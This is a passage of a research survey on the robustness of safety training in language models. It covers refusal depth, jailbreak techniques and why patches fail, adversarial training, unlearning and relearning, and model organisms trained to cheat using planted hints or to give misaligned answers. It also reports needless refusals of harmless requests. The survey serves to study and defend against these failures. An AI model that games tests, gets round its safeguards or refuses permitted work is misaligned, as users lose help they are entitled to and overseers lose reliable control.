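Recovery training needs special examples, but the order of ordinary examples can also affect how far into an answer safety training has an effect. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) measured, on a logarithmic scale, how much less likely safety training made each token of an unsafe answer. Between positions 20 and 100, training in ordered stages raised the average reduction from 3.3 to 9.0. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token was about 27 times less likely than in the unaligned model without the stages, and about 8,000 times less likely with them.

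"Depth" can also refer to the layers of the network rather than a token's position in the answer. Nguyen, Dras and Naseem (2026), in *Beyond Shallow Alignment*, studied depth in this sense by training the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen3 8B in three ways. The first was supervised fine-tuning on plain answers, the second added written reasoning that justified each decision to help or refuse, and the third, ORPO, trained on pairs of preferred and rejected answers, much like DPO.

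In Llama and Qwen, plain fine-tuning and ORPO produced a refusal direction that was strongest in the middle-to-late layers and then weakened. The direction grew gradually through the network when the training data included reasoning. The researchers copied activity between runs on harmful and harmless prompts to find which components affected refusal. In Llama, the strongest component after plain fine-tuning was a single attention head, which worked against refusal. After reasoning training, it was an MLP in one of the last layers, while ORPO spread the effect over several MLPs. So a refusal direction that builds up gradually can still depend heavily on one component.

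The methods also led to different behaviour. The next table shows the share of 2,000 jailbreak prompts that succeeded against each model and the share of 250 harmless but alarming-sounding requests that it refused.

| Training | Llama: jailbreaks | Llama: harmless refused | Gemma: jailbreaks | Gemma: harmless refused | Qwen: jailbreaks | Qwen: harmless refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 55.5% | 6.0% | 59.1% | 0.4% | 51.2% | 17.2% |
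| Plain answers | 47.8% | 59.6% | 44.2% | 36.0% | 35.3% | 62.4% |
| Answers with reasoning | 45.3% | 42.8% | 38.6% | 0.8% | 36.6% | 24.0% |
| ORPO | 21.8% | 34.4% | 3.4% | 31.6% | 18.8% | 32.0% |

Reasoning mainly reduced needless refusals. It did little better than plain answers on these jailbreaks, although on a second, smaller set it lowered the jailbreak success rate in Llama from 34.3% to 6.7%. ORPO resisted jailbreaks best, but it needed paired answers and therefore used different prompts, so the training method may not explain all of its advantage. Nguyen and colleagues did not test reinforcement learning, which developers of large models use widely.

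### Moving the decision before the answer

A reasoning model writes a chain of thought before its answer, so it has more text in which to decide whether to refuse. Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi (2025), in *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?*, studied this in four open reasoning models. They generated several chains of thought for each of 1,946 prompts, then several answers from each chain. Answers that shared a chain agreed much more often than answers that shared only a prompt, so the models made at least part of the decision while reasoning.

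In a version of Llama 8B trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, however, the first sentence of the reasoning chain often determined whether the model refused or complied. For one request, answers averaged 0.00 after one opening sentence and 0.98 after another with nearly the same meaning, on a scale from 0 (refusal) to 1 (full compliance). The decision formed more gradually in gpt-oss-20b, which was trained with reinforcement learning and explicitly taught to reason about safety rules. Yamaguchi and colleagues suspect that imitation produces text that looks like deliberation but doesn't serve the same function, though the two models also differ in size. The comparison used only prompts where the choice of chain changed the outcome, so it does not describe how these models handle most requests.

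The decision to refuse can also go wrong at the end of the reasoning. *Refusal Falls off a Cliff* (2025) found that in several reasoning models, the internal refusal signal was strong through most of the reasoning, then dropped sharply in the last few tokens before the answer. Strengthening only the start of the reasoning may not prevent this drop.

Several newer methods train models to reason about safety in a set order. In *FalseReject*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2025) wrote training answers that separate the safe and unsafe readings of an alarming request, help with the safe one and warn about the other. A Llama 3 8B model trained on 12,000 general reasoning examples handled 17% of one set of harmful requests safely. Adding 1,300 *FalseReject* examples to the training data raised this to 100%.

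The *FalseReject* models also diverged from their base models well beyond the first five tokens, which the researchers took as a sign of deeper alignment. But they measured this on refusals of harmless requests, whereas Qi and colleagues used harmful answers. High divergence on these refusals may only mean that the fine-tuned model is more likely to stop refusing and help. The separate *FalseReject* jailbreak tests, in which resistance held steady or improved, are better evidence of safety.

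Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SAVeR²*, applied a similar idea to reasoning models with between 1.5 billion and 671 billion parameters, by far the widest range in this work. They first trained the models to assess a request, identify any harmful intent, explain it, refuse and suggest something safer. They then used reinforcement learning with separate scores for the safety reasoning, the absence of harmful content, the agreement between reasoning and answer, and the usefulness of the answer. They argue that a single overall score is easier to game. They report better safety and fewer needless refusals than earlier methods, with no loss of general reasoning ability.

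Other designs make the decision explicit. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) trains models derived from DeepSeek-R1 to decide whether to refuse before they start reasoning. *SHALLOWDEFEND* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, which can reason before answering, to write a short assessment of the user's intent, then a one-word decision, then the reply. In one version, the reward was based on whether the decision was correct for a conversation already known to be harmful or harmless.

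On attacks spread over several turns of conversation, training raised Llama's average rate of safe replies from 59.9% to 90.4% and Qwen's from 46.1% to 93.4%. Asking the models for the same format without training gave only 66.3% and 71.8%. Training changed the models' probabilities throughout the assessment, most strongly near the decision, and much less in the reply that followed.

Ma and colleagues then overwrote the decision to see whether it controlled the reply. A forced refusal made even the untrained models reply safely every time. A forced decision to comply made the untrained models much less safe, but the trained ones remained far safer, so training had affected the reply as well as the decision. This protection was limited when a harmful passage followed a forced refusal. The trained Llama model gradually became less safe, while the trained Qwen model did little better than the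 untrained one.

The design therefore still makes safety depend on a short stretch of text, but by that point the model has already considered the request. This is a reasonable defence against users who can only send messages, though it protects much less against someone who can write part of the model's output. The design also made both models more cautious, and Qwen refused 26.4% of harmless but alarming-sounding requests, up from 7.2%.

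### Failures that shallow refusal does not explain

Few of these methods have published results on the strongest current models. Most of the detailed work used open models with 7 to 20 billion parameters. *SAVeR²* includes results at 671 billion parameters, but they concern performance, not where in the answer refusal takes hold. Safety training may change a model's output without fully changing its internal representations, but *EvalSafetyGap* (Ulurmak and Kurban, 2026), a survey of 373 studies, treats this as a hypothesis about particular models and interventions, not a settled explanation.

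Shallow refusal explains well why a harmful opening or a few steps of fine-tuning can defeat safety training. It explains less about requests that the model fails to recognise as harmful, because a model that is able to refuse at any point in its answer may still comply if it does not recognise the harm. *Reasoning Structure Matters for Safety Alignment of Reasoning Models* (2026) trained models to assess harm before anything else, but the models still missed harmful intent behind innocent-sounding wording and refused some harmless requests that contained words such as "kill".

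*Do Reasoning LLMs Refuse What They Infer in Long Contexts?* (2026) tested this kind of failure directly by scattering the parts of a harmful request through a long text, so that the model had to work out the aim. It compared a 7-billion-parameter reasoning model with two safety-trained versions, one trained on a small, carefully filtered set of safety examples and the other trained to begin its reasoning with a short safety reminder. Both versions refused every harmful request that they found stated outright in the text, but they refused less reliably when they had to piece the request together. They also refused 36.4% and 41.2% of harmless requests, up from 1.6% for the original model.

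## Why jailbreaks persist after each fix

A model may comply with a harmful request because it does not recognise the harm, or because something else in the prompt outweighs its training to refuse. *Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) attributes the first failure to mismatched generalisation and the second to competing objectives, both of which arise from how developers train models. Both leave gaps in what safety training covers, which suggests that fixing one jailbreak will often leave others working.

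### Competing objectives and mismatched generalisation

Training pushes a chat model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests. These aims rarely conflict in ordinary use, but some prompts create *competing objectives*, where the model can refuse only by breaking an instruction or writing an unlikely continuation. Shallow refusal makes this worse, because a model that has started to comply tends to continue.

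*Mismatched generalisation* means that a model's safety training carries over to fewer kinds of input than its abilities do. A model learns many languages, codes and formats in pretraining, but few of them appear in its safety data. It may therefore understand a harmful request in an unusual form and answer it instead of refusing.

In spring 2023, Wei and colleagues tested OpenAI's GPT-4 and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests based on the companies' safety testing. When they asked plainly, GPT-4 answered one request and Claude answered none. They then tried 28 variations of each request, most of them jailbreaks, and for every request at least one variation worked on each model.

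Anthropic had apparently patched Claude against role-play jailbreaks by training it to refuse harmful role play. These jailbreaks never worked on Claude, although the best of them worked on GPT-4 for 75% of requests. Claude also refused a harmless request in the same role-play format. But a combination of other techniques succeeded on 84% of the harmful requests. Wei and colleagues had no version of Claude without the role-play training, so they could not measure whether that training had helped against other techniques.

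GPT-4's ability to read a common text encoding gave it a weakness that the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo did not have. When both models were tested with encoded requests, GPT-3.5 Turbo usually failed to understand them. GPT-4 could read them, and in one version of the test it gave harmful answers to 34% of the requests.

This evidence is indirect because outsiders could not inspect either company's training data. *A Domain-Based Taxonomy of Jailbreak Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models* (2025) still describes the two causes as a prominent hypothesis.

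### What each cause predicts about a patch

A toy example with invented numbers illustrates how competing objectives would let jailbreaks persist after a fix. Suppose a model complies whenever its helping score is higher than its refusing score. A plain harmful request scores 2 for helping and 5 for refusing, so the model refuses. A jailbreak raises the helping score to 6, and the model complies. Developers then train the model to add 3 to the refusing score whenever it recognises this jailbreak. The refusing score rises to 8 and the model refuses again, but a different jailbreak that also raises the helping score to 6 still succeeds.

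The developers could instead add 3 to the refusing score for every request. That blocks both jailbreaks, but it also affects harmless requests. A question about killing weeds that used to score 4 for helping and 2 for refusing now scores 4 and 5, so the model refuses it. If competing objectives are the cause, narrow patches should leave other jailbreaks working, and broad ones should produce needless refusals. Better data can reduce these refusals by helping the model distinguish questions about weeds from questions about weapons. Wei and colleagues argued that a larger model would still have the conflict, because the conflict comes from what training rewards. The method behind GPT-4, for example, penalised the model for moving too far from its base model even during safety training.

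If the cause is instead mismatched generalisation, jailbreaks lie among inputs that the model can handle but its safety training does not reach, and a patch covers only one region of them. More examples from a region already covered should do little to prevent further jailbreaks, while more varied examples should help. A larger model can handle more kinds of input, so the uncovered area can grow unless safety training expands with it.

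Combinations of techniques make full coverage even harder. Ten techniques, used alone or in any combination, give 2¹⁰ − 1 = 1,023 possible attacks, and a model that resists each technique separately may not resist them together. *Generalization Limits of Reinforcement Learning Alignment* (2026) tests this hypothesis. In *Jailbroken*, combinations were among the most effective jailbreaks.

Neither cause makes patching futile, because a patch may protect against more than the jailbreak that prompted it. If each patch blocked a tenth of the jailbreaks that still worked, ten patches would leave about 35% of them (0.9¹⁰), and fifty would leave about 0.5%. If each patch blocked only the exact attack that developers had seen, they might never catch up with new attacks. Comparing how well a defence works against familiar and unfamiliar attacks gives an idea of which case is closer to the truth.

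### Training against attacks and against disturbed activity

In *adversarial training*, developers repeatedly generate attacks on a model and train it to refuse them. *Latent adversarial training* disturbs the model's internal activity instead of its prompt. Let x be the activity that a harmful request produces in the residual stream. Each round of training first finds the disturbance δ, up to a fixed size, that makes a harmful answer most likely:

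choose δ to minimise L(x + δ, harmful answer)

It then adjusts the weights so that the model refuses despite that disturbance:

choose the weights to minimise L(x + δ, refusal)

L is the prediction error, which is low when the model gives that answer a high probability. In *Latent Adversarial Training Improves Robustness to Persistent Harmful Behaviors in LLMs*, Sheshadri, Guo and colleagues (2024) applied such disturbances at four layers. They expected the method to generalise well because activity inside the network represents more abstract features than the text does. Two jailbreaks with no words in common might change this activity in similar ways, so training against one disturbance could protect against both.

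The table shows the share of attacks that succeeded. The adversarial training used only automatic text search, so the other rows show how far its protection extended beyond that method. For Llama 3, plain refusal training is the control, because the latent version combined it with disturbances to the model's input layer.

| Attack | Llama 2: original | Llama 2: adversarial training | Llama 3: original | Llama 3: plain refusal training | Llama 3: latent adversarial training |
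|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic text search | 16.8% | 0.7% | 19.7% | 3.9% | 0.9% |
| A related search method | 8.2% | 0.0% | 15.1% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| Text search with many harmful examples | 20.8% | 2.6% | 16.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% |
| Rewording by another model | 17.7% | 6.5% | 8.9% | 14.3% | 3.3% |
| Harmful opening supplied | 27.7% | 7.3% | 48.8% | 13.5% | 6.8% |

Adversarial training cut the success of the attack used in training by a factor of 24. It also protected against other attacks, but this protection was weaker the more an attack differed from that one. It cut the success of rewording and harmful openings, which differed most, by factors of 2.7 and 3.8. Some of the improvement may also come from the ordinary refusal training that was part of the method.

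Latent adversarial training used no text attacks, so all five attacks in the table were new to the model. It did better than plain refusal training against each of them. The difference was largest for rewording, to which plain refusal training had made the original model more vulnerable. Llama 3's score on a general knowledge test fell from 63.8% to 61.3%, but it still answered 99.8% of harmless requests. On Llama 2, the latent method also needed less than 1/700 as many passes through the network as the adversarial training did.

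These success rates may be too high, because Sheshadri and colleagues found that their automatic grader sometimes counted failed attacks as successes. But they also found working jailbreaks by hand, so broader protection still left gaps. They cite work by Hubinger and colleagues showing that adversarial training could even strengthen hidden behaviour in a model deliberately trained to misbehave when the prompt suggested that the year was 2024.

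### Rapid response to new jailbreaks

Developers can also accept that some jailbreaks will succeed and try to shorten how long they work. Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) simulated this in *Rapid Response* with six kinds of jailbreak and three chat models, each behind a classifier that screened prompts. They took one successful example of each kind, had a language model write up to 1,000 variations on it, and trained the classifier on these variations and harmless prompts.

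This lowered the success rate of the same kinds of jailbreak by 99.6% on average, with little increase in refusals of harmless prompts. The reduction was 93.6% for altered versions that the classifier had not seen, which might use a different code or add a new instruction to a familiar attack. These versions test whether the defence covers an attacker's next modification. The experiment has no comparable figure for an entirely new kind of jailbreak.

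Filters that matched specific text patterns also worked very well on the familiar attacks, but they lost much more of their effect on the altered attacks than the trained classifier did. Generating more variations of each example attack greatly improved the classifier.

Peng and colleagues assumed that developers could identify a successful jailbreak after it happens, which may be difficult if attackers keep it private. The method also doesn't change the chat model's weights, so the original jailbreak works again if someone removes the classifier.

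### Why a fixed list of jailbreaks overstates robustness

Suppose two equally robust models each fall to a random 10% of a large collection of jailbreaks. A tester keeps only the jailbreaks that beat the older model and tries them on the newer one. The older model resists 0% of this list and the newer one resists about 90%, entirely because of how the tester chose the list.

Some of this probably affects the figures for GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, compared with 59% for its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a fixed set of jailbreaks written by models trying to beat earlier GPT models, and acknowledges that those earlier models should be expected to score lower. For half of the prompts, OpenAI used an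 attacker that had not supplied training data. This makes it less likely that Astra had simply learned the test, but if that attacker was also targeting older models, the comparison still favours Astra.

A list also understates what someone can achieve by trying repeatedly. If each attempt has an independent chance p of success, the chance that at least one of n attempts works is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, an attacker who makes 100 independent attempts has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once. Real attempts are not independent, but a 99% refusal rate can still offer little protection against a persistent attacker. Ulurmak and Kurban recommend that researchers fix the number of attempts in advance and report it.

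OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that could respond to its answers over several turns, and counted it as robust only if it withstood every attempt. Astra did better than earlier models even though these attackers were quite different from the ones used in training. This is better evidence of generalisation than the result on the fixed set, but *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next* points out that the worst-case score was still far from 100%. Peng and colleagues note that new defences often fail against testers who adapt to them, sometimes within hours of release.

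Grading adds another source of error. *AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) checked its automatic grader against human judgements and found that the grader had missed 21 of 85 successful jailbreaks of Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro.

Fixed lists of known jailbreaks are still useful for checking that old patches work. OpenAI tested Astra together with its outer safeguards and found no material regressions on previously known jailbreaks. A search for new techniques then found more jailbreaks, which OpenAI also patched. Artificial Analysis' *Toward a safer future* (2026) introduces a public safety index that uses common attack techniques. It describes the current version as a starting point and says more sophisticated attacks will follow.

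### Finding a jailbreak now takes more effort

The effort needed to find a jailbreak has risen sharply for some models, which is the strongest reply to the claim that patching is futile. If every patch merely sent attackers to another jailbreak that was just as easy to find, that effort would stay about the same. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* found that one model took 40 times as much expert effort to jailbreak as another released six months earlier. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk by a member of the institute, gave the times as about ten minutes for the earlier model and seven hours for the later one. The institute still found vulnerabilities in every system it tested.

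The improvement did not extend to every kind of request. Davies reported that jailbreaks took about five hours for biological misuse but ten minutes for other harmful content, and attributed the gains to engineering investment. Models' general ability explained only about 10% of the variation in their resistance to jailbreaks. This supports Wei and colleagues' argument that scale alone would not solve the problem, but gives little reason to think more capable models are inevitably easier to jailbreak.

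Tests in 2026 also show both progress and remaining weaknesses. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that the institute took six hours to develop a *universal jailbreak*, one that works across many requests, for GPT-5.5's cybersecurity safeguards. The security website Penligent, citing OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.6, reports that the institute found such jailbreaks in every round of pre-launch testing, some within hours. OpenAI patched the ones it received. These times are no longer than the seven hours from 2025, but the models and subjects differ, so the comparison cannot show whether the time needed to find a jailbreak has stopped rising.

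FAR.AI's *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) estimated the cost of finding a jailbreak that worked on more than three quarters of the harmful requests in a subject. The research nonprofit searched for jailbreaks by automatically combining known techniques. Finding an attack that worked in every subject tested cost $58 for xAI's Grok 4.5 and less than $300 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. FAR.AI found no universal jailbreak for GPT-5.6 Sol or Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, and estimated that finding one this way would cost more than $14,000.

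GPT-5.6 resisted FAR.AI's tests after government testers had repeatedly jailbroken it. OpenAI's patches may partly explain this. The tests were also easier because FAR.AI left out attacks that adapt to a model's refusals, as The Cognitive Revolution's *Is Offense or Defense Dominant?* explains.

Most of these measurements cover whole systems, including filters around the model, so they do not show how much the model's own training contributed. Astra's results on biological requests, which measure only the model's responses, suggest that training helped too. Astra scored 0.998 for handling the most serious requests safely, compared with 0.943 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and 0.978 for avoiding needless refusals, compared with 0.989 for Sol. This looks like the trade-off expected from competing objectives. But GPT-5.5 scored lower than Astra on both measures, at 0.958 and 0.917, so better training can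 improve both at once.

There is also evidence of progress on mismatched generalisation. *A red-team study of Anthropic Fable 5 & Opus 4.8 models* (2026) tried automated jailbreaks on 7,826 harmful requests and found that fixed ways of disguising a request, the kind of attack that succeeded against GPT-4 in 2023, hardly worked any more. Most of the remaining successes came from attacks that adapted to the models' answers.

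The difficulty of finding a jailbreak protects a system only until someone finds one and shares it, so the speed of patching also matters. If developers block each jailbreak after a day, and finding a new one takes seven hours of expert work instead of ten minutes, an attacker must spend those seven hours for each day of access. OpenAI runs a round-the-clock programme to investigate and fix new jailbreaks. Developers cannot patch copies of a model that people have already downloaded. Davies reported that models with downloadable weights were about 15 times easier to jailbreak than closed ones.

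## Relapse after unlearning and after behavioural suppression

People who download a model can jailbreak it or train it further, and further training may bring back what safety fine-tuning suppressed. For dangerous knowledge, such as how to make a pathogen more infectious, the surest protection would be a model that no longer contains it. *Unlearning* is training meant to remove particular knowledge or abilities from a model. Researchers can train the model again afterwards to test whether current methods remove the knowledge or abilities, or only make them harder to reach.

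### How unlearning methods work

A developer starts with a forget set, which contains material the model should lose, and a retain set, which contains material it should keep. The training then minimises a combination of two losses:

L = α₁ L(forget) + α₂ L(retain)

The numbers α₁ and α₂ set the balance between forgetting and keeping. *Improving LLM Unlearning Robustness via Random Perturbations* (Dang, Hoang and colleagues, 2025) describes two widely used classes of method, which differ mainly in how they define the forget loss.

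One class works on the model's output. Ordinary training lowers the prediction error on a text, and *gradient ascent* raises it. Prediction error has no upper limit, so gradient ascent keeps pushing long after the model has stopped producing the text, and this can damage everything else the model does. Negative preference optimisation (NPO) eases off as the text becomes less likely. Its forget loss is

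L(forget) = (2/β) log(1 + r^β)

where r is the text's probability under the current model divided by its probability under the original, and β is a positive setting. Relative to gradient ascent, NPO pushes with a strength of 2r^β / (1 + r^β). This is 1 at the start, when r = 1. If β is 1, it falls to 0.18 when the text has become ten times less likely and to 0.02 when it has become a hundred times less likely. Both methods usually add a retain loss, such as the KL divergence from the original model on the retain set.

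The other class works on activity inside the network. Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) picks one layer and minimises

α₁ ‖z(forget) − cu‖² + α₂ ‖z(retain) − z₀(retain)‖²

Here z is the activity in the residual stream, z₀ is the original model's activity on the same text, u is a fixed random direction and c sets how far to push. The first term moves the activity for all forget-set text towards the same meaningless point, so later layers receive noise. The second term keeps the activity for other text close to z₀.

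This can work very well on a standard test. Dang, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond forgetting*, used a close variant that adds a random vector to the original activity. In Zephyr 7B, it cut the score on a test of hazardous biology and cybersecurity knowledge from 54.4% to 25.6%, about what guessing would achieve, while the general knowledge score fell only from 58.4% to 55.9%. When they replaced the random vector with one associated with truthful answers, the hazardous score still fell to 28.2%, and the model also became more truthful on a separate test. Since two very different vectors lowered the hazardous score by almost the same amount, the method is probably masking the knowledge rather than finding and deleting it.

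A model that has learned to scramble its activity whenever certain words appear should also do worse on harmless questions containing those words. Hu, Kale and colleagues (2025) tested this with BLUR, a benchmark for cases where forget and retain material overlap. They took general multiple-choice questions and replaced wrong options with terms from the forget set. An RMU model's accuracy fell from 61.0% to 49.7%. The change had little effect on gradient ascent and NPO models.

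Those models had more trouble when one prompt combined two questions. After gradient ascent on Harry Potter material, a Llama 2 model reproduced 31% of the original model's wording on questions about other fiction, but only 14% when a Harry Potter question came first. Hu and colleagues give no matching figure for the original model, so some of this drop may come from asking two questions at once.

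### The relearning test and its control

A *relearning test* briefly trains an unlearned model and measures how fast the removed knowledge comes back. It can reveal knowledge that other tests miss. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026) found that brief retraining often revived models whose performance had collapsed during unlearning, unlike jailbreaks, other prompt attacks and worked examples in the prompt, none of which worked.

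The proper control is a model that never saw the material but gets the same brief retraining. Suppose retraining raises an unlearned model's score from 25% to 60%. If the control rises to 55%, the retraining mostly taught the answers afresh. If the control reaches only 27%, the unlearned model must still have contained most of what it recovered.

Few studies run this control, because it requires repeating the original training without the forget set. Hu and colleagues call comparison with a model trained this way the gold standard but consider it impractical for large language models. Researchers can more easily retrain on one part of the forget set and test on the rest, or use facts about invented people, which a model could not have learned anywhere else.

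### Reversible and irreversible forgetting

Xu and colleagues classify forgetting by whether retraining can reverse it and whether it also ruins the model's other abilities. Developers want forgetting that is irreversible but leaves those abilities intact.

Most of the detailed results come from Yi-6B, an open model that scored 78.9% on a forget set of scientific abstracts and code, and 65.5% on the retain set. After a single unlearning request, gradient ascent with a KL penalty reduced the forget score to 66–71%, depending on the learning rate. One pass of retraining on the forget set brought it back to about 77%.

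Xu and colleagues then made 100 requests in a row, using gradient ascent without a retain loss. The table shows the scores before and after retraining on the combined forget sets.

| Learning rate | Forget set: unlearned | Forget set: retrained | Retain set: unlearned | Retain set: retrained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000003 | 16.8% | 80.8% | 14.4% | 65.2% |
| 0.000005 | 9.1% | 80.0% | 6.2% | 65.0% |
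| 0.00003 | 0.0% | 2.1% | 0.0% | 1.8% |

At the two lower rates, the model looked ruined but recovered completely. At the highest rate, the forgetting was irreversible, but only because the training had destroyed the whole model. The scores straight after unlearning were poor predictors of this difference. Activity inside the network was a much better predictor, since it had drifted about twelve times further from the original at the highest rate than at the middle one.

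Retraining on the forget set must have taught the model some of it again, and there was no control model that had never been trained on that set to show how much. The retain set gives better evidence of hidden knowledge. The model's score on it rose from 6.2% to 65.0% even though the retraining data did not include it, so most of that knowledge must have survived.

One method came closer to irreversible forgetting by updating only the weights with the most influence on the forget set. It lowered the forget score to 37.8%, and retraining on half of the retain set raised this only to 46.9%. In a harsher unlearning run, retraining on unrelated data raised the score from 27.8% to 31.5%. Xu and colleagues call this forgetting "seemingly" irreversible. The caution is justified because they did not retrain these models on any of the forget set, and in their main experiments retraining on a tenth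 of it had been enough to restore performance. The method also lowered the model's score on the retain set by 10 to 14 points.

### Neurons that hide an answer

Yang, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Erase or Hide?*, looked for the cause of this fragility in individual neurons. They measured each neuron's influence on a forgotten answer as

influence = h × ∂P/∂h

where h is the neuron's activity and P is the probability of the answer. The influence is positive if the neuron makes the answer more likely and negative if it makes the answer less likely. Erasing a fact should shrink the positive influences. But when they made Llama 3.2 3B forget facts about celebrities, most methods did more to strengthen negative influences. The neurons that supported the answer were largely still there, and other neurons now opposed them. Yang and colleagues call the opposing ones *spurious unlearning neurons*.

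Further training can restore knowledge that unlearning seemed to remove. In one experiment, each model was retrained on a tenth of the forgotten facts and tested on other facts it had got wrong after unlearning. Each question had three options, so guessing would score about 33%. The model unlearned with gradient ascent reached 68.4% and the RMU model 52.6%, but the NPO model reached only 18.3%. These are the best scores at any point during retraining, so they make recovery look somewhat stronger than it would in a typical run.

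Yang and colleagues then penalized any growth in negative influence, so training had to weaken the supporting neurons. With this method, called SSIUU, retraining recovered only 14.8%. This result supports their explanation better than the influence scores alone, because it shows what happens when training can't rely on opposing neurons.

The researchers repeated the test with invented authors, where lucky guesses help much less. After DPO training to make the model forget these authors, its answers had a 20% overlap with the correct wording. Retraining on a tenth of the forget set raised the overlap on the rest to 87%. With SSIUU, the overlap rose from 18% to 32%, so even the best method left some of the information recoverable.

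### Harmless data that brings knowledge back

Knowledge can also return when the new training data contains none of the forgotten answers, which researchers call *benign relearning*. To test this on a model that has unlearned Harry Potter trivia, BLUR includes a description of Harry, text about wizards and magic, and *Lorem ipsum* filler. After unlearning by gradient ascent, the model reproduced 29% of the original answers' wording. Training on the description raised this to 49%, and training on the text about magic raised it to 35%. The filler hardly raised it at all. Hu and colleagues concluded that the model recovers more when the training text is closer in topic to what it unlearned.

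Yoon, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Benign Relearning*, found a flaw in this comparison. The three texts differed in length, and one pass through a longer text gives the model more weight updates. When the researchers trained on each text for the same number of updates and took the best score reached during training, most of the advantage of related text disappeared. On Harry Potter, even the filler worked about as well as the description.

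They suspected that sentence form matters more than topic, and tested this with a Llama 2 7B model trained on 200 invented authors. They made it unlearn ten of them, then checked whether it could still give their full names. One retraining set asked other questions about the same authors, such as where Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti was born. The other asked for the full names of different authors, in nearly the same words as the test. To compare the wording, Yoon and colleagues used

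similarity = 1 − d / (length of the longer sentence)

where d is the smallest number of single-character edits that turns one sentence into the other. The questions about other authors' names had an average similarity of 0.45 to the test, and the questions about the same authors 0.23.

After 50 steps of gradient ascent, training on questions about the same authors restored no names, even though some of the questions contained them. Training on questions about different authors restored forgotten names after a few updates. The missing control is less of a problem in this test, because a model that had never seen an invented name would be very unlikely to produce it in full after training on questions about someone else.

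Unlearned facts seem to return because unlearning mostly suppresses the wrong words. An answer such as "The full name of the author is Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti" consists of a stock phrase and a name. The stock phrase recurs throughout the forget set, so every example makes it less likely, and its prediction error rose faster than that of the names. Training on similar sentences restores the phrase, and the name follows. This resembles refusals that depend on their first few words, except that here suppressing the opening keeps the model from stating a fact.

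As a simple remedy, Yoon and colleagues had GPT-4o rephrase the questions in many different ways before unlearning. After 50 steps of unlearning on the varied questions, retraining restored no names. The model also retained more of the knowledge it was meant to keep. Its overlap with correct answers about the other 190 authors was 41%, compared with 10% after unlearning without rephrasing, which had badly damaged the model.

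### Keeping the material out from the start

A developer can avoid hidden knowledge by filtering the material out before pretraining. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) removed text related to biological threats from the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on the rest. The filtered models resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on such text, about 300 million tokens. That was more than ten times what existing post-training safeguards withstood, and the researchers saw no loss of unrelated abilities.

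A model trained on filtered data has no knowledge of the filtered subject to recover, so an attacker must teach it from scratch. Filtering makes this harder but not impossible. It also does not stop a model from using dangerous information supplied in the prompt or by a search tool.

The method suits knowledge that a developer can identify years before anyone misuses it. It helps much less with behaviour that emerges late in training. For instance, a model can learn to cheat on tests during reinforcement learning, when repeating the pretraining would be very expensive. Developers who find such a problem usually have to suppress it in the existing model.

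### Two models that misbehave on purpose

He and colleagues studied how long this kind of suppression lasts, using *model organisms*, which are models that researchers train to misbehave so that they can test remedies. In only one of their two organisms does something in the prompt trigger the behaviour.

The cheating model was trained on 2,000 multiple-choice questions, 80% of which came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer. The hint might be a piece of grading code, a data field, a system note or a claim such as "A Stanford professor believes the answer is C". In the training answers, the reasoning brings up the hint partway through and ends by following it. He and colleagues measured cheating as the share of questions that the model answered correctly without the hint but with the planted option when the hint was present. This share was 26.1% for the original GPT-OSS-20B and 70.3% after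 the training.

The other organism was trained only to write insecure code, on 6,000 examples, but it then gave harmful answers to unrelated questions. For example, it might suggest trying expired medicines when a user said they were bored. An automatic grader rated 29.5% of its answers to eight open-ended questions as misaligned.

This difference limits the training examples a developer can write. To train against cheating, He and colleagues could write 1,000 examples that contained a hint but did not use it in the answer. The harmful answers had no such cue, so the team used 500 general safety examples written by Claude Opus 4.6.

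They compared supervised fine-tuning on these examples with gradient ascent on the bad data and with GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that samples several answers to a prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. They also adapted Qi and colleagues' recovery training. For the insecure-code model, they added methods other researchers designed for this problem, including further training on secure code.

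A low rate of misbehaviour isn't enough to show that a method works. On the smaller Qwen3-4B, gradient ascent cut cheating from 71.9% to 0.6%, the lowest rate of any method. But the model then answered only 0.7% of the questions with hints correctly, so it had stopped cheating only because it had stopped giving useful answers.

### How PEARL works

In ordinary reinforcement learning, a model that usually starts well gets little practice at recovering from a bad start, as Qi et al. had pointed out for refusals. He et al. argue that later training may push the model back towards those bad starts. Their method, Prefix-Expanded Adversarial Reinforcement Learning (PEARL), trains the model to recover from them.

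Before training, PEARL samples 50 answers to each prompt from the misbehaving model and stores the bad ones. A short round of supervised fine-tuning can follow. Then, for each prompt, the model writes several answers from scratch and several continuations of stored bad answers, each cut off at a random point. For the cheating model the cut comes within the first 256 tokens, and for the insecure-code model within the first 40. PEARL scores only the text that the model has just written, then calculates

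A = (r − μ) / σ

where r is the score of one continuation, and μ and σ are the mean and standard deviation of the scores from the same starting point. Training makes continuations with a positive A more likely and those with a negative A less likely.

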